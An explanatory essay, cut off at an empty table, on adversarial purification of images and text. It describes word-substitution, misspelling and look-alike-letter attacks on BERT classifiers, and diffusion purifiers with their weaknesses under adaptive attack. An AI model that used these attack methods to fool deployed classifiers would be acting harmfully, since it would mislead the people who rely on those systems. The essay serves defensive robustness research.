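# Why adversarial purification is harder for text than for images

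## Adversarial inputs, tokens and the idea of purification

Adversarial purification defends a machine-learning model against inputs that someone may have tampered with. A separate procedure cleans each input before the model reads it, without changing the model itself. Researchers developed the method for images, where cleaning usually means adding random noise to a picture and letting a second model rebuild it. They began applying it to text about five years later, where it is much less obvious what kind of noise to use.

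*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what a purifier has to clean, taken from AG News, a collection of articles sorted into science, business, world and sports. The headline reads "E-mail scam targets police chief", and the sentence under it reports that Wiltshire Police warned about phishing after someone targeted its fraud squad chief. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, correctly labels the item as science. An attack program then changes "police chief" to "gendarmerie chief" and "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". This changes four of the 17 words, and the classifier now labels the item as world news.

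The altered item is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err, though a person would still give the original answer. The change, here the four swapped words, is the perturbation. The program is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It is a substitution attack, meaning that it swaps a few words for near-synonyms or plausible alternatives. TextFooler needs only the classifier's output scores, not access to its internals. It searches greedily through a list of candidates for each word, here 12. With 50 candidates per word, it needed only three swaps to flip the same item ("hoax battalion leiter") and left "police chief" unchanged.

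Moraffah and colleagues describe such changes as "human-unrecognizable", which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. In another, "Consumer Prices Down, Industry Output Up" becomes "Eaters Pricing Down, Departments Product Arriba". *Is BERT Really Robust?* sets a stricter standard, requiring an attacked text to keep its meaning, read naturally and leave a human reader's answer unchanged. "Deception battalion massa" fails at least the naturalness requirement. In practice, attacks meet only the weaker condition that a reader would still know what the item is about.

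The damage to the classifier is still large. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, ran TextFooler against a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. They measured after-attack accuracy, the share of test inputs the classifier still gets right after the attack. On AG News, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 32.8% with 12 candidate replacements per word, and to 19.4% with 50. IMDb film reviews average 220 words, against 40 for the news items, so the attacker has many more words to change. With 50 candidates per word, accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.1% to 2.8%, even though the task has only two possible answers.

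Attacks on images look quite different. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a perturbation changes a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" (the labels appear in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the perturbation moved the values by a single step on that scale, too little for anyone to see. Later tests allow slightly larger changes. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) allowed up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, and judged the result barely perceptible. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used 8 steps for the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and 4 for the photographs in ImageNet.

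Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why such a small step can matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get w·x, so a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072, and a large n makes up for a small ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their attack computes whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error J, and moves the value by ε in that direction: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out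 in the sum, and Song and colleagues found that they reduce accuracy far less.

An attacker cannot make many tiny changes to the Wiltshire item. It has 17 words, and changing one means replacing it with a different word.

### Tokens, embeddings and masked language models

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A rare word such as "gendarmerie" may take several. The model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use, typically tens of thousands of entries long, and each token enters the model as its number in that list. These numbers are only labels, so entries 200 and 201 may be unrelated, whereas colour values 200 and 201 in an image are nearly the same colour.

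The model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers it can calculate with, for each token. Embeddings of related words tend to lie near one another, and one can add to and subtract from them much as one can with pixel values. But while every whole number between 0 and 255 is a valid colour value, a point halfway between the embeddings of "police" and "gendarmerie" usually isn't the embedding of any word.

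Purification also needs a way to rebuild a damaged input, and researchers use a generative model for this. Such a model learns what ordinary data look like well enough to produce new examples or estimate how probable a given one is. For text, the obvious candidate has been the masked language model, which learns to fill blanks from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard one. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that its training hides 15% of the tokens in each passage and has the model predict them. If someone blanks the word before "chief" in the Wiltshire headline, such a model ranks the tokens that might go there, and "police" should rank well above "gendarmerie". Autoregressive models such as GPT-3 predict the next token only from the earlier ones. They write fluent text, but their basic training doesn't prepare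 them to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence.

### Add noise, rebuild, classify

In its standard form for images, purification has three steps.

1. The defender adds random noise to the input, whether or not anyone has attacked it. For images this is Gaussian noise: random numbers from a bell curve of spread σ, added to every value.
2. A generative model that has learned from clean data removes the noise and so rebuilds the input.
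3. The classifier, unchanged, reads the rebuilt input.

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) gives two reasons for adding noise to an attacked image before repairing it. If the attacked image is x + ν, where x is the original and ν the perturbation, the rebuilding model receives x + ν + ε, where ε now stands for the Gaussian noise. The attacker has to keep ν small so that people do not notice it, but the defender has no such limit, so ε can be large enough to "screen out" ν. The noise also turns an unfamiliar kind of input into a familiar one, because the rebuilding model was trained only on images with Gaussian noise and never on attacked images.

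Defenders like the scheme because it requires little of them. The generative model trains on clean data, without using any attack or the classifier, and Yoon and colleagues point out that it does not even need category labels. A defender can therefore put the same purifier in front of a classifier already in use, and the purifier may stop attacks that nobody had thought of when it was built.

Adversarial training, the standard alternative, mixes adversarial examples into the classifier's training data. The defender therefore has to retrain the classifier and choose in advance which attacks to prepare for. Nie and colleagues cite figures for a network trained against colour changes of up to 8 steps, which kept 49.0% accuracy under that attack but 4.8% under one that slightly warps the picture.

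Purification should be even more attractive for text than for images. Several defences against word swaps assume that the defender knows the attacker's list of candidate words, and Li and colleagues object that no real defender would have it. A purifier that restores ordinary language would not need the list.

### From images to text

Song and colleagues presented purification as a new family of defences in 2017. They trained a generative model on clean images and found that it typically gave adversarial images a probability several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although the two looked alike to a person. They attributed this to attacks moving images outside the distribution the classifier was trained on. Their purifier, PixelDefend, moves an image back towards that distribution by replacing each pixel value in turn with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original.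 Under the strongest attack they tried, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 32% to 70%. PixelDefend has the second and third steps of the later recipe but not the first, which is adding noise.

The same is true of *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), which uses a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator G is trained to make images from short lists of random numbers, while a second network is trained to distinguish them from real images. After training, Defense-GAN searches for the list z whose image G(z) is closest to the attacked image x, by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖², and gives G(z) to the classifier. Because the generator has learned to produce only images that resemble clean ones, this should remove much of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing, which are among the easiest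 images in the field.

Energy-based models came next. Such a model assigns each image a number, its energy, which is low for images like those it learned from. The purifier moves the attacked image towards lower energy in many small steps, adding a little random noise at each. The drawback was the number of steps, typically more than 1,000 per image according to Yoon and colleagues. They trained their own model to remove Gaussian noise directly, which took far fewer steps. Their first version withstood most attacks but not a strong one that took the whole purification process into account, so they added Gaussian noise at the start. In 2022 Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to undo noise step by step.

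Early successes in this line of work should be treated with some caution. PixelDefend's 70% was measured against attacks on the classifier alone. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system and is designed by someone who knows the defence. In a comparison by Nie and colleagues, PixelDefend's accuracy under such an attack was 9%, while the energy-based purifier reached 54.9% and that of Yoon and colleagues 70.0%. A 2019 purifier that masked parts of the image and reconstructed them, as the first text purifiers would later do with text, reached only 15%. *PurSAMERE* (2026) cites evidence that newer purifiers that rely on randomness also become significantly less accurate under strong adaptive attacks.

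In 2022, Li and colleagues made what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to use purification against text attacks. They blanked out random tokens, or inserted extra blanks, and had BERT fill them in. However, they trained the blank-filling model and the classifier together, and so lost part of the appeal of purification, which is that the classifier can be left unchanged. Two years later, Moraffah and colleagues could name only this one predecessor. They dropped the noise and had GPT-3.5, a large language model, rewrite the whole text. The classifier again labelled the Wiltshire item as science, but the instructions had given GPT-3.5 the correct label, and the rewritten version still contained "deception battalion massa". *ExplainableGuard* (2025) also uses a large language model, which repairs the text and gives a reason for each repair, for instance that "gurl" looks like a deliberate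 misspelling of "girl". The field remains small. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers that involve diffusion models or similar denoising methods in attack and defence, lists three defences for text classifiers.

Moraffah and colleagues attribute this slow start to the discrete nature of text, which they think makes it infeasible to apply the image methods directly. Li and colleagues also see discreteness as the difficulty, but they call random masking "similar to" adding Gaussian noise. The two are only loosely similar, because Gaussian noise changes every value in an image, including the attacked ones, and still leaves the image recognisable if σ is not too large. Masking removes the tokens it hits and leaves the others exactly as the attacker left them, so "gendarmerie" either disappears or stays unchanged. This leaves open which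 noise, if any, could do for tokens what Gaussian noise does for pixels.

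## How Gaussian noise purifies images, and what it depends on

Many recent image purifiers build on DiffPure, a 2022 method by Nie and colleagues that uses a diffusion model already trained to generate images. Such a model normally starts from pure noise at time t = 1 and works back to a clean image at t = 0. DiffPure starts from the image that needs purifying, adds noise up to an early time t*, and runs the model back from there.

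### Adding the noise and taking it out

A single formula gives the noised image:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here x_a is the attacked image, and ε contains one random number for each value in the image, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The factor α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the result is mostly image when t* is small and almost all noise when t* is near 1. The noise schedule β(t) determines how fast α(t) falls, through α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). Nie and colleagues increase β linearly with t, so noise is added slowly at first and then faster.

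The way back takes many small steps. At each step a neural network estimates the score s(x, t), the direction in which x would have to change to become more probable among images with that amount of noise. This amounts to estimating the noise itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, show that the score is the network's estimate of ε with the sign reversed, divided by √(1 − α(t)). A step of length h changes the image like this, where z is fresh Gaussian noise:

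x ← x + ½β(t)h · x + β(t)h · s(x, t) + √(β(t)h) · z

The term in x restores the contrast that the image lost in the forward process, and the score term removes a little of the estimated noise. The term in z adds some new noise, which is very important even though the procedure is meant to clean the image. DiffPure uses a step size of h = 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps.

Nie and colleagues tested this with an adaptive form of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value and t* = 0.1, the classifier was 70.6% accurate under attack with the purifier and 0% without it. Purification lowered its accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 89.0%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps and t* = 0.15, the method reached 67.8% on clean images and 40.9% on attacked ones. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger attacks have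 since cut the 70.6% on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%.

### Two theorems and a trade-off

Nie and colleagues justify the added noise with their Theorem 3.1. It concerns the distribution p of clean images and the distribution q of attacked ones. Write p_t and q_t for what these become after noise up to time t, and D(p_t‖q_t) for their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are that is zero only when they coincide. Then

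∂D(p_t‖q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only if p_t and q_t are already the same. The proof also gives the speed: the divergence falls at ½β(t) times the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that growing noise will wash the perturbation out. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) draws the further conclusion that clean and attacked images probably look alike once the model has denoised them.

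The theorem supports less than that. It holds for any two distributions that are smooth enough, whether or not an attack produced one of them. Noise therefore also brings pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs, and noise that blanks or replaces tokens likewise brings different texts closer together. The theorem also gives no value of t* at which the divergence becomes negligible. Nguyen and colleagues add that it does not guarantee that a purified picture still belongs to its original class. In their example, data cluster around 1 and −1, and a point from the cluster at 1 can pick up enough noise that the reverse process moves it to the cluster at −1.

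Theorem 3.2 covers this second danger. It limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s, where γ = ½∫₀^{t*} β(s) ds

The perturbation is ε_a. The constant C_δ depends on the number of values in the image and on the probability 1 − δ with which the bound holds, and C_s comes from an assumed limit on the size of the score. Increasing t* increases γ, which increases the distance the bound allows.

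The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when no purification takes place, so it cannot show that purifying an image brings it nearer to the original. In the proof, the process without the score term lowers the image's contrast, restores it, and adds noise in both the forward and reverse directions, but it leaves the perturbation ε_a at exactly its original size. Any removal of the perturbation must therefore come from the score, which the trained network supplies, and the proof assumes only that the score is not too large.

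Together, the theorems suggest that an intermediate value of t* is best, and experiments support this. As Nie and colleagues raised t* on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy after attack rose and then fell. Accuracy after attack peaked at t* = 0.075 for changes of up to 8 steps per value and at t* = 0.15 for an attack that slightly warps the picture. They attribute the difference to warping being the larger disturbance.

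How well purification works also depends heavily on what the classifier has to recognise. On photographs of celebrities' faces, Nie and colleagues could raise t* as far as 0.5. A classifier that detects eyeglasses still scored 93.8% on clean photographs and 90.6% after an attack of up to 16 steps. One that detects smiles fell from 87.6% to 59.1% under the same attack.

### How much of the perturbation is left at t* = 0.1

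One can calculate how well the noise covers the perturbation on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same public diffusion model, let β run from 0.1 to 20. The integral of β up to t* = 0.1 is 0.1095, so α = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896. The picture keeps √0.896 ≈ 0.947 of its contrast, and the noise has a spread of √0.104 ≈ 0.322. Diffusion models usually work with colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 8 steps out of 255 becomes 16/255 ≈ 0.063. The reduced contrast shrinks this to 0.059, or 0.18 of the noise's spread.

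The noise hides such a change in any single value, but the attacker may have changed all 3,072 values, and the small changes add up. Suppose an observer has both the clean picture and the attacked one and must say which a noised copy came from. The observer can multiply each value of the copy by +1 or −1, according to the direction of the attacker's change, and add up the results. In this sum, the perturbation grows with the number of values, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, √3,072 ≈ 55. The two possible sums therefore lie 55 × 0.18 ≈ 10 spreads apart, and the observer would be wrong about once in six million tries.

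The same calculation for other values of t* gives the following:

| t* | Contrast left | Spread of noise | Change per value, in spreads | Gap over 3,072 values, in spreads | Observer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 97% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.6 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 10.2 | under 0.001% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 0.46 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 8% |
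| 0.5 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 31% |

The observer starts to have real difficulty only around t* = 0.3, well past the point where DiffPure does best on CIFAR-10. The gap is wider for larger pictures. If each value in a 256 × 256 ImageNet picture is changed by 4 steps, with t* = 0.15 and the same schedule, the change is only 0.06 spreads per value, but the gap over the whole picture is about 27 spreads.

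These figures depend on the colour scale. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the gap at t* = 0.1 would be half as wide, and the observer would be wrong about once in 200 tries. The figures also assume that the observer knows exactly what the attacker did, which a purifier does not. And Theorem 3.1 compares whole populations of images, which can overlap more than a single picture and its altered copy do. Even so, the theorem shows only that noise brings the populations closer together, not by how much, and the perturbation is still in the picture at the noise levels in use.

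The perturbation also remains in a form that could mislead a classifier. The observer's sum is the same kind as Goodfellow and colleagues' w·x. If the weights were all of similar size, the perturbation would still move that sum about ten times as far as the noise typically does, even though the noise hides the perturbation in each individual pixel.

Theorem 3.2 allows the purified picture to end up much farther from the original than the attacked one was. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, the middle term at t* = 0.1 is about 27.5, while the perturbation has a length of about 3.5 in the same units.

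### What removes the perturbation

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models move an attacked image further from the clean original, so it rejects the idea that purification works by moving the image back. The paper attributes the gain in accuracy to randomness and compression instead. Most strong attacks compute which small change would raise the classifier's error, and if the purifier draws new noise on every run, the answer changes each time. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a system harder to attack without necessarily making it less vulnerable. Compression means that, with the random draws held fixed, the diffusion model maps a region of possible images onto a much smaller one. The paper links the genuine part of the robustness gain to how strongly a model compresses.

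An experiment by Nie and colleagues fits the first of these causes. They kept the forward noise but replaced the reverse process with an equivalent one that lacks the z term and so adds no fresh noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed (from 89.0% to 90.8%), but after-attack accuracy fell by about 30 points, from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Nie and colleagues deny that gradient masking explains their results. If it did, an attack that needs no gradients should do better than one that relies on them. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did worse in their tests, leaving accuracy at 85.4%. This shows that gradients still helped the attacker, but not that the attacker was using them as effectively as possible. The later fall to 46.8% suggests that the attacker could have used them better.

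Zhang and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had combined the forward and reverse processes out of habit, without testing whether purification needed both. Their method, COUP, skips the forward noise and feeds the attacked image directly into the reverse process, as if it were already a noised image at t* = 0.1. They report that COUP withstands attack better than DiffPure. They argue that either process alone supplies enough noise to drown out the perturbation, and that using both only increases the risk of changing what the picture shows. In one of their examples, DiffPure turns a frog into something like a bird.

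Without the forward noise, the network receives a clean-looking picture instead of the noisy kind it is designed for, and Zhang and colleagues found that it removed real detail, including an aeroplane's wing. In a set of failed cases, the classifier's confidence in the right answer collapsed after about 90 steps. COUP counters this by also moving the image, at every step, in the direction that makes the classifier more confident of its current answer. Its accuracy under AutoAttack reached 73.1%, against DiffPure's 70.6%, and Zhang and colleagues credit the guidance with most of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues object that the classifier's current answer may be the attacker's, in which case guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class. Guidance also makes the purifier dependent on the classifier.

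Work on speech suggests the opposite. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, study systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. In a preliminary test, they switched off the reverse process of a diffusion purifier for audio, so the system received the noisy recording without any denoising. Error rates under attack stayed very close to those of the full purifier. They then trained a network that predicts a helpful noise for each recording and mixes it with ordinary Gaussian noise. Because this method needs no denoising, it takes about 0.014 seconds per second of speech.

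Zhang and colleagues left out the forward noise and Bai and colleagues left out the denoiser, but both kept some random noise on every value. The speech result probably doesn't fully carry over to images, since Nie and colleagues state that noised images cannot be classified directly. But it suggests that how much repair an input needs depends on how well the system that receives the purifier's output handles noise.

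### Choosing how much noise to add, and where

DiffPure uses one t* for every image in a dataset. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the best t* differs from image to image, and that cleaner images need less noise. Their method uses the size of the score to estimate how far an image is from ordinary ones, and sets t* based on that estimate. They report higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

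Another refinement varies the noise across an image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to the picture. Perturbations are not spread evenly over these frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) criticises uniform noise for ignoring this and adds more noise to the frequencies that an attack is likely to have altered. Such a method is somewhat less general because it relies on an assumption about what perturbations look like.

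Nguyen and colleagues' method, NADD, adds the most noise, with a spread of up to 16 relative to the picture. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting is about 0.34 on the same scale. At 16, a plain diffusion model can no longer recover a recognisable panda. To recover the picture, NADD mixes the model's own update at each reverse step with a pull towards a copy of the input image shifted a short distance in a random direction.

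This pull toward the input is a problem when the input is an attacked image. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on until the end, after-attack accuracy dropped almost to zero because the process rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture. They therefore switch it off once the remaining noise level is down to about 0.6. The model then continues denoising without it, from a noise level much closer to DiffPure's than to 16, so the huge initial noise may contribute less to the cleaning than its size would lead one to expect. Nguyen and colleagues do credit the initial noise with removing the perturbation, and they conjecture that it is also important for deceiving attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model.

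NADD still achieved 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the stronger attack that cut DiffPure to 46.8%, and the two methods had almost the same clean accuracy. On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.2% under AutoAttack and took about one second per image, compared with four for DiffPure.

### The conditions behind the method

For all their differences, these purifiers rely on a few properties of images and of Gaussian noise:

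- Every value can change a little without changing what the picture shows. At t* = 0.1 the defender alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once, and after denoising the classifier still gets 89% of clean pictures right.
- The perturbation is much smaller than the content that the classifier needs, which leaves room for a t* that disturbs the one more than the other. Where there is less room, the method does worse. With t* = 0.125 for all attacks, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy against changes of up to 8 steps but 55.0% against warping.
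- The noise reaches every value. The defender does not have to find out where the attacker has been, and no part of the perturbation gets through untouched.
- The denoiser has learned from data with the same kind of noise. Its training covers every noise level on the way back from t*, so a noised attacked image looks to it much like a noised clean one. COUP shows that one can depart from this, at the price of lost detail.

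Masking does not meet the third condition because it leaves the unmasked values unchanged. This may partly explain why the 2019 masking purifier kept 15% accuracy under an adaptive attack where DiffPure kept 81.4%, although the two also differ in how they reconstruct the image.

A diffusion model can still purify an input that breaks one of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested their purifier on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and so replaces values outright, much as a word swap does. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 92.6%, even without the classifier's guidance. The test was mild, since the classifier already scored 87.8% without purification. Damaged pixels are also easy to repair from the surrounding ones, because a pixel usually has nearly the same colour as its neighbours.

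## Why changes to words and characters are hard to model as noise

A damaged word is harder to recover from its neighbours than a damaged pixel. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is blanked out, a masked language model could just as well fill in "dog". Two of them later built the first text purifier, which relies on filling blanks in this way.

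To copy the image method, a defender needs a way to repair the text and a noise that covers whatever the attacker changed. The noise is hard to choose because attackers change text in several quite different ways.

### What attackers change

Li, Song and Qiu call substitution attacks the most widely used kind. TextFooler, the attack on the Wiltshire item, deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the classifier's scores change. For each important word, it collects up to 50 words with nearby embeddings and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It then drops any that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one list of numbers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that attacks on BERT changed 6.1% of the words in film reviews (about 13 of 215) and 22.0% in news items (about 9 of 43).

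BERT-Attack, introduced by Li, Ma and colleagues, chooses replacement words from BERT's predictions for each position, without masking the original word. It changed 4.4% of the words in reviews and 15.4% in news, fewer than TextFooler, and lowered the classifiers' accuracy slightly more. In one review it turned "i highly recommend it" into "i inordinately recommend it", which sounds odd. In another it replaced "story" with "plot", which hardly any reader would notice.

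Programs such as DeepWordBug misspell words, usually by changing a letter or two in each word they pick. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a word that the model does not recognise but that a reader easily corrects. Readers notice the typos, but a few may not make them suspicious. In a comparison in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps, fooled an older type of network on 86.7% of film reviews by changing 6.9% of the words.

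An attacker can also replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most typefaces, so a reader doesn't notice the swap, but a computer stores them as different numbers, 97 and 1072.

Finally, an attacker can leave the original text unchanged and append anything from a few words to a few dozen tokens. Readers notice the addition at once, especially if it is gibberish, but can ignore it.

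These attacks resemble different kinds of noise. Replacing random words resembles a substitution attack, and replacing random letters resembles misspelling. Neither looks much like an appended string, which changes the length of the text and puts the whole perturbation in one place. Choosing the noise is easier for images, because Gaussian noise affects every small change to the colour values in the same way, however the attacker produced it.

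### No small steps and no agreed distance

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by one step in 255. The smallest possible change to a text is one character, and even that may give the model a different token. Morris and colleagues argue that text has no clear counterpart to an indistinguishable change in an image, since two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Look-alike letters are an exception for human readers, but the model still receives a different symbol.

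Image purifiers rely on the perturbation being smaller than the image's content, but an altered word in a text is as large as any other word. If a defender blanks words in the Wiltshire item at random, "phishing", which the classifier needs, is as likely to disappear as "gendarmerie", which it doesn't need.

To decide how much noise to add, a defender also has to know how much the attacker may change the text, which requires a way to measure distance. Counting changed letters does not work well. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Turning "summer's" into "winter's" changes four letters and reverses the meaning. They also give a version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's", which is much further from the original by this count but keeps its meaning.

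Most substitution attacks measure distance by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but their thresholds differ. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares four attacks. BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.2 between the original and altered text, TextFooler requires 0.878, and BAE, which like BERT-Attack takes its candidate replacements from BERT, requires 0.936. PWWS picks synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and sets no threshold.

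Even with a fixed threshold, an attack's success rate depends heavily on which texts it compares. TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version, so the text can drift further from the original with each swap. When Hauser and colleagues kept its thresholds but compared every version with the original, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News, and from 90% to 49% on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp.

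Human judgements about which word changes preserve meaning can also be unreliable. In a trial run, Hauser and colleagues asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Many said yes for "good" and "bad", presumably because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers had to add a note explaining that fitting the context was not enough.

### Counting the possible changes

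Suppose an attacker may change 4 words in a news item of 40 and has 50 candidates for each. There are 91,390 ways to choose the four words and 50⁴ = 6.25 million ways to replace them, so the number of possible texts is

C(40, 4) × 50⁴ ≈ 5.7 × 10¹¹.

For a film review of 215 words with 13 changes, the same calculation gives about 10⁴² altered versions. Even the 17-word Wiltshire item has 49 million, with four changes and 12 candidates per word.

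Li, Song and Qiu argue that adversarial training is hard to apply to text because there are so many possible perturbations that a defender can train on only a tiny fraction of them. Moraffah and colleagues make a related point about purification, that finding the perturbation is a combinatorial problem because the attacker manipulates combinations of words.

Images can be altered in far more ways than text, so the number of possible changes does not explain why text is harder to purify. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 steps has 17 options per value, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures. Image purifiers can cope with this because all of those pictures lie close to the original, and Gaussian noise covers the whole region without anyone having to list what is in it. Altered texts do not form such a region. To design noise that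 reaches them, a defender has to know which words count as neighbours, and text lacks the distance measure needed to identify them.

The large number of possible changes hardly slows the attacker. TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries to the classifier per news item, and BERT-Attack needed 213. Most possible changes are harmless, so the attacker has to choose carefully, as in attacks on images. When TextFooler still replaced 22% of the words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on the news items was 80.8% instead of 12.5%.

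### Altered text that looks ordinary

PixelDefend assumed that attacked images are improbable even when they look normal. Substitution attacks can produce text that is still probable, because they put in ordinary words. Someone who reads only the altered review has no reason to suspect that "plot" was once "story", and nothing in the text would lead a language model that restores ordinary language to change it back.

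How hard it is to tell substituted words from ordinary text depends on the attack. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the classifier's training data. On AG News, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 736 times and the median substitute 18 times. For BERT-Attack, the figures were 585 and 344. Rarity could therefore help a purifier detect TextFooler's substitutes, but it would help much less with BERT-Attack's. This may be one reason why Li, Song and Qiu's purifier worked less well against BERT-Attack.

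Readers also spot some of the changes. Morris and colleagues showed people a mix of real film-review sentences and ones that TextFooler had altered, and asked which were which. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They still mistook altered sentences for real ones in 430 of the 1,000 judgements of altered sentences.

The same word counts by Hauser and colleagues suggest that the attacks work partly by removing evidence of the true category, not just by exploiting a quirk of the classifier. Of the words that TextFooler removed from news items, 67% had their highest relative frequency in the item's true category, compared with 25% of the substitutes. Since there are four categories, 25% is what one would expect from words unrelated to the category. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image makes small changes that leave the evidence in place, so a purifier only has to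 avoid destroying it, whereas a text purifier may have to restore it.

### One letter, different tokens

A misspelling usually turns a common word, which is a single token, into a very rare one, which takes several. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "whale" becoming "wahle". A tokenizer might split this into "wa" and "hle", giving the model two tokens whose embeddings have nothing to do with whales.

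Belinkov and Bisk (2017) show in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* that changing one or two letters per word can sharply reduce translation quality. They scored German-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Nematus, a system that reads pieces of words, scored 34.2 on clean text. Its score fell to 3.4 when they swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more, and to 0.6 when they replaced one letter per word with the letter on an adjacent keyboard key.

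They also had a German speaker and Nematus translate a passage with scrambled letters. The speaker had no trouble. Nematus copied most of the words unchanged and translated "speilt", a scrambled form of "spielt" (plays), as "splashed".

Systems that read individual characters also failed, so tokens explain only part of the problem. One system that builds each word's representation from its letters fell from 34.8 to 9.3 after the swaps and to 6.4 after the keyboard typos. These tests were harsh because they damaged nearly every word. When Karpukhin and colleagues put real spelling mistakes into 2.4% of the German tokens, their system, which also builds word representations from letters, lost only 1.5 points.

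Misspellings are awkward to purify because they can change the number of tokens. Noise that replaces tokens one for one keeps the number fixed, so it can't imitate or undo a misspelling that splits one token into three. If the defender blanks out "hle" in "wahle" and leaves "wa", the model that fills the blank has to continue from a fragment that the attacker produced. Noise on characters suits misspellings better, but if the attacker replaced "police" with "gendarmerie", it would almost never change the word back.

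Substitution attacks also have to deal with words that are split into several pieces, but this can be handled fairly easily. If BERT splits a word into three pieces and offers 48 candidates for each, there are 110,592 combinations, which BERT-Attack ranks by how likely they are under BERT. When Li, Ma and colleagues ran the attack without changing any multi-piece words, it still cut accuracy on Yelp reviews to 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full attack.

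### Whether one noise can stand in for another

A defender might hope that a model accustomed to one sort of corruption would handle the others. Belinkov and Bisk tested this for translation. They made human errors by collecting real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners, and inserting them wherever a matching word occurred, which was in about 40% of the French words. They then trained a simple system, which represents a word by the average of its letters, on different kinds of corrupted French. These are its BLEU scores:

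| Training text | Tested on keyboard typos | Tested on human errors |
|---|---|---|
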